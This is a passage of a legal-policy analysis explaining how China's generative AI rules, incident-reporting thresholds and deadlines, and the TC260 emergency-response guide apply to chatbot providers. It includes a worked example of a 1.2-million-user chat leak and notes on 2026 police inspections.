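The Interim Measures still applied in late 2026. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), issued on 20 November, cites them as the basis for the continuing filing of generative AI services. By 31 October, 1,245 services had completed filing, and another 955 applications or functions that call a filed model had registered with local offices. The notice gives no sign that the Measures had been amended, though it might not mention a change to a single article.

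The table covers the articles of the Interim Measures that matter most in an incident.

| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open | What the guide adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (scope) | Providers must follow the measures if they offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China | Who counts as "the public" | Advice for providers and for the departments that respond to incidents |
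| 13 (stable service) | Providers must keep the service safe, stable and continuous | How long an outage may last | Steps for recovery and for testing the service |
| 14 (illegal content) | Providers must stop and remove illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities | How quickly to report, to which authority and in what detail | Severity levels, response plans and a distinction between immediate and routine reports |
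| 15 (complaints) | Providers must offer an easy way to complain and publish their process and response times | How long a response may take, and when complaints amount to an incident | Monitoring and alerts, which could draw on complaints |
| 17 (assessment and filing) | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and an algorithm filing | What the assessment should test | Plans, training and drills that a provider could show an assessor |
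| 19 (inspection) | Providers must cooperate with inspectors and explain their training data and algorithms | Whether inspectors should ask for emergency plans or incident records | Regular evaluations and a system for recording lessons |
| 21 (penalties) | Authorities apply the penalties in existing laws or, where those have none, can warn, criticise publicly, order corrections and in serious cases suspend the service | The size of any fine | Nothing, because the guide has no penalties |

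Article 14 has no minimum severity. Read literally, it requires a provider to report even one illegal answer given to one user. A large chatbot may produce such answers every day, and regulators are unlikely to want a separate urgent report on each. The guide offers a way to sort them, since it recommends only routine reporting at Level 4. Article 14 sets no deadline, so a routine report of a mild incident may well satisfy it, but failing to report the incident at all would not.

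It's less clear which wrong answers are illegal. Article 4 bans content such as incitement to subvert the state, terrorist propaganda, pornography, and false and harmful information that other laws prohibit. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a painkiller, its answer is false and possibly harmful, but other laws may not prohibit it. The provider should correct the answer, but it is debatable whether Article 14 also requires the provider to report it. The guide treats false information as a possible incident whether or not it is illegal.

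Article 14 also covers users who break the law. If a customer uses a chatbot to write malware, the provider must take measures such as warning the customer, restricting functions or suspending the account. It must also keep records and report the case.

A provider that suspended a dangerous service for a few hours would have a good defence against a claim that it had breached the continuity requirement in Article 13. The same article also requires services to be safe, and Article 14 expressly requires providers to stop generating illegal content.

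Under Article 2, the Interim Measures don't apply to generative AI that a company uses only internally, such as a bank's chatbot for its own staff. The bank would still have to report a large leak from that chatbot, because the Incident Reporting Measures apply whether or not the public can use a system.

### Who must report, and how quickly?

According to Morgan Lewis, the Incident Reporting Measures apply to all network operators in China, including foreign companies that provide online services there. That covers practically any generative AI provider. A firm hired to run or protect a network must tell its client about an incident and help report it, but the client remains responsible for making the report, according to CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025).

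Reporting is mandatory for incidents that are at least "relatively large", the third most severe of four grades. An appendix to the measures lists conditions for each grade, and an incident generally has to meet only one to fall into that grade. The table gives the minimum for some of these conditions.

| Condition | Relatively large | Major | Particularly major |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People whose personal information leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
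| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |
| Views of illegal content after an attacker tampers with a site or platform | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Reposts of such content on social platforms | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Complete outage of critical information infrastructure | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |

Critical information infrastructure means systems the state considers vital, such as power and transport networks. Its operators have one hour to report to the police and the department that oversees its protection. Central government agencies have two hours to report to their own cybersecurity departments. Everyone else has four hours to report to the provincial office of the CAC, which then has one hour to tell the national office if the incident is major or worse. Most chatbot companies would fall under the four-hour rule.

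Few companies will understand an incident within four hours, so the measures let them limit the first report to the organisation's details and the basic facts, such as when and where staff found the problem, how serious it seems and what they have done about it. They can add the suspected cause, clues about the attacker and any request for help later. A victim of ransomware must also report the amount demanded, the payment method and the deadline. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the operator must submit a final report on its cause, the response, the damage, who was responsible and the lessons learned.

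CMS notes that the measures set no fines of their own. The authorities apply the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and other legislation. If a late, missing or false report leads to serious consequences, both the company and the people responsible face heavier penalties.

The authorities can also reduce or waive a penalty. According to Morgan Lewis, an operator may qualify if it had reasonable protections in place, followed its emergency plan, effectively limited the harm and reported on time. This gives providers a legal reason to write and follow the kind of plan TC260 recommends, although the plan doesn't have to be based on TC260's guide.

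### Do the two sets of levels match?

The guide and the binding rules both grade incidents on four levels, using similar factors. CMS lists the factors in the binding rules as the effect on the organisations involved, the business loss and the harm to society. TC260 recommends immediate reporting from Level 3 upwards, and the binding duty to report starts at the third grade, so the guide's Level 3 is probably meant to correspond to "relatively large".

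The guide and the binding rules could still grade the same incident differently. For the altered chatbot in the previous section, which gave 600 people a fraudster's phone number, Level 3 seemed a reasonable estimate under the guide. Under the binding appendix, 600 answers are far below the 10,000 views needed for a "relatively large" incident, and a few dozen victims may not have lost 5 million yuan between them. It isn't clear whether users' losses count towards that figure. CMS reads the definition as excluding personal problems such as online fraud from mandatory reporting. The guide could therefore recommend an immediate report where the Incident Reporting Measures set no deadline. If the binding grade is higher than the guide's, the provider has to follow the binding grade.

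The guide and the binding appendix differ more on illegal content. Under the guide, a model can cause a content incident without any attacker. The appendix's specific conditions on illegal content apply only when someone has attacked and tampered with a website or platform, so a chatbot that produces illegal answers on its own doesn't meet them.

Illegal output without an attack might still meet a catch-all condition, which covers other cybersecurity incidents that seriously affect social order or the public interest. A software defect can cause a cybersecurity incident, but the incident must harm a network, an information system, or its data and applications. A regulator could argue that a chatbot giving illegal answers is a damaged application, while a provider could reply that the software is running normally and the harm is to readers. The provider's reading seems closer to the text,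 so in most cases such output would lead to a report under Article 14 of the Interim Measures rather than a four-hour report.

### An example: a leak of 1.2 million people's chats

Suppose a chatbot company discovers at nine on a Monday morning that someone has copied the chat records of 1.2 million registered users in China. The company doesn't run critical information infrastructure.

The Cybersecurity Law requires the company to activate its emergency plan immediately, take remedial action and report the incident, but it doesn't specify the remedy. Closing the exposed database is an obvious first step, but taking the whole chatbot offline may be unnecessary if the attacker reached only stored records. TC260 advises calling in a standing response team and following a plan written specifically for data leaks.

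The leak exceeds the threshold of 1 million people, so the company must report it to the provincial CAC office by one o'clock. The threshold is measured in people, not messages. If staff have found millions of messages but don't yet know how many users wrote them, they should send a preliminary report instead of spending the four hours counting.

Under the guide, the company might grade the leak as Level 3 or Level 2. Level 2 might apply because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and AI Safety in China gave a mass leak of sensitive data as its example of that level. Under the binding rules, the leak is "relatively large", because a leak normally becomes "major" only when it affects 10 million people. The difference in grading doesn't affect the deadline in this case.

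The company may also have to warn its users. Article 9 of the Interim Measures gives providers the legal responsibilities of anyone who handles personal information. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, those include telling the people affected by a leak, unless the company has effectively prevented harm to them.

The leak may also reveal an earlier violation of the law. Article 11 of the Interim Measures prohibits providers from collecting unnecessary personal information and from illegally keeping chat records that identify users. Inspectors could reasonably ask why the company still had all these conversations, and a good response to the leak on Monday wouldn't excuse any illegal storage over the previous two years.

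The company has 30 days after resolving the incident to submit the final report. The review that TC260 recommends would supply most of the report's contents. A purely "blameless" review, of the kind Zhang and colleagues favour, would not be enough, because the report has to address responsibility. The company could hold a blameless review first and decide on responsibility separately. Repeating the incident as a drill would be good practice but isn't required.

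If the leak had affected 900,000 people, it would have fallen below the numerical threshold. The four-hour deadline would then have applied only if the leak met another condition, such as a direct loss of 5 million yuan. The company would still have had a general duty to report under the Cybersecurity Law.

### Emergency plans and the security assessment

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment but doesn't mention emergency plans. GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), covers them. Its introduction describes it as support for filing, registration, testing and evaluation. Under Section 5.3, providers are to establish "model emergency management measures" and deal promptly with any safety problems they find while running a service.

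An appendix describes how to check this. The assessor reads the provider's monitoring documents and looks for the emergency measures, records of monitoring, and records of how staff handled security problems. If any of these are missing, the provider fails that item. The appendix marks some other items as optional, such as storing safety annotation data separately, but not this one. The appendix is for reference, so an assessor might use another method.

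The standard doesn't specify what the emergency measures should contain. The guide is most useful to a provider preparing for an assessment on this point, because it offers a ready-made structure of incident types, levels and phases. The standard is more precise than the guide on other points. For example, the guide recommends keyword libraries, while the appendix to the standard calls for at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. The appendix also calls for at least 2,000 questions to test generated content, updated monthly.

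A provider that meets the standard will still have incidents, because the standard requires only that at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers be free of the 31 listed risks. A model can therefore pass with 100 risky answers to 1,000 test questions. The questions are designed to elicit risky answers, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower, but a service with millions of users would still produce many risky answers.

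There is no direct evidence that assessors use the guide. GB/T 45654-2025 came out before the guide was final, and the only document it lists as indispensable for applying the standard is a glossary of security terms. An assessor judging whether an emergency plan is reasonable might well consult the guide, particularly since TC260 also proposed and administers the standard. That is an inference from the committee's position, and an assessor could equally accept a sound plan based on ordinary cybersecurity practice.

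China amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, a month after TC260 finished the guide. Zhang and colleagues say the law now addresses AI risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight, and endorses using AI in cybersecurity. They don't report any new duty for providers to write an emergency plan or report AI incidents. The additions seem to set a direction for government policy and could support more specific rules later. For a provider dealing with an incident, the older duty to activate an emergency plan and report the incident matters more. CMS cites this duty as Article 25, its number before the amendment.

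### Police inspections in 2026

Between the start of 2026 and early July, the police tested more than 1,500 AI applications and got more than 30,000 information security risks corrected, or about 20 per application, according to Beijing Daily's *公安部：发现整改百万余个网络安全隐患* (2026). The figures don't show how serious the risks were or how many involved emergency planning.

New inspection rules from the Ministry of Public Security took effect on 1 October. Xinhua reports that they cover network operators and organisations that handle data or personal information. Police can inspect online or in person, and can order corrections, issue a formal warning letter or impose a penalty. Only police at city level or above can organise remote tests that probe for vulnerabilities or simulate an attack. Before an on-site inspection, police must inform the CAC's offices and the industry regulator, and should inspect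 jointly with them where possible.

Inspectors check whether a company has met its legal duties. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to activate an emergency plan when an incident occurs, so inspectors have grounds to ask for one. They might then judge the plan's quality against TC260's advice, but there is no direct evidence that they do.

In its notice of 6 December, the ministry's cyber bureau criticised safety systems that exist only on paper. It also warned companies that filing is an entry procedure and doesn't prove that a service is safe. The bureau wants compliance work to go beyond checking whether a company has a system of rules and examine whether the company can trace where its data came from and explain how people use it. The notice doesn't assess the guide or mention emergency plans specifically.

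The bureau was especially firm that a company whose application runs on another company's model counts as a provider itself and has to complete its own registration and security assessment, even if the model's developer has completed its filing. The same reasoning should apply to emergencies, so a small company whose chatbot runs on a large developer's model can't assume that the developer's emergency plan covers the small company's users, databases and reporting deadlines.
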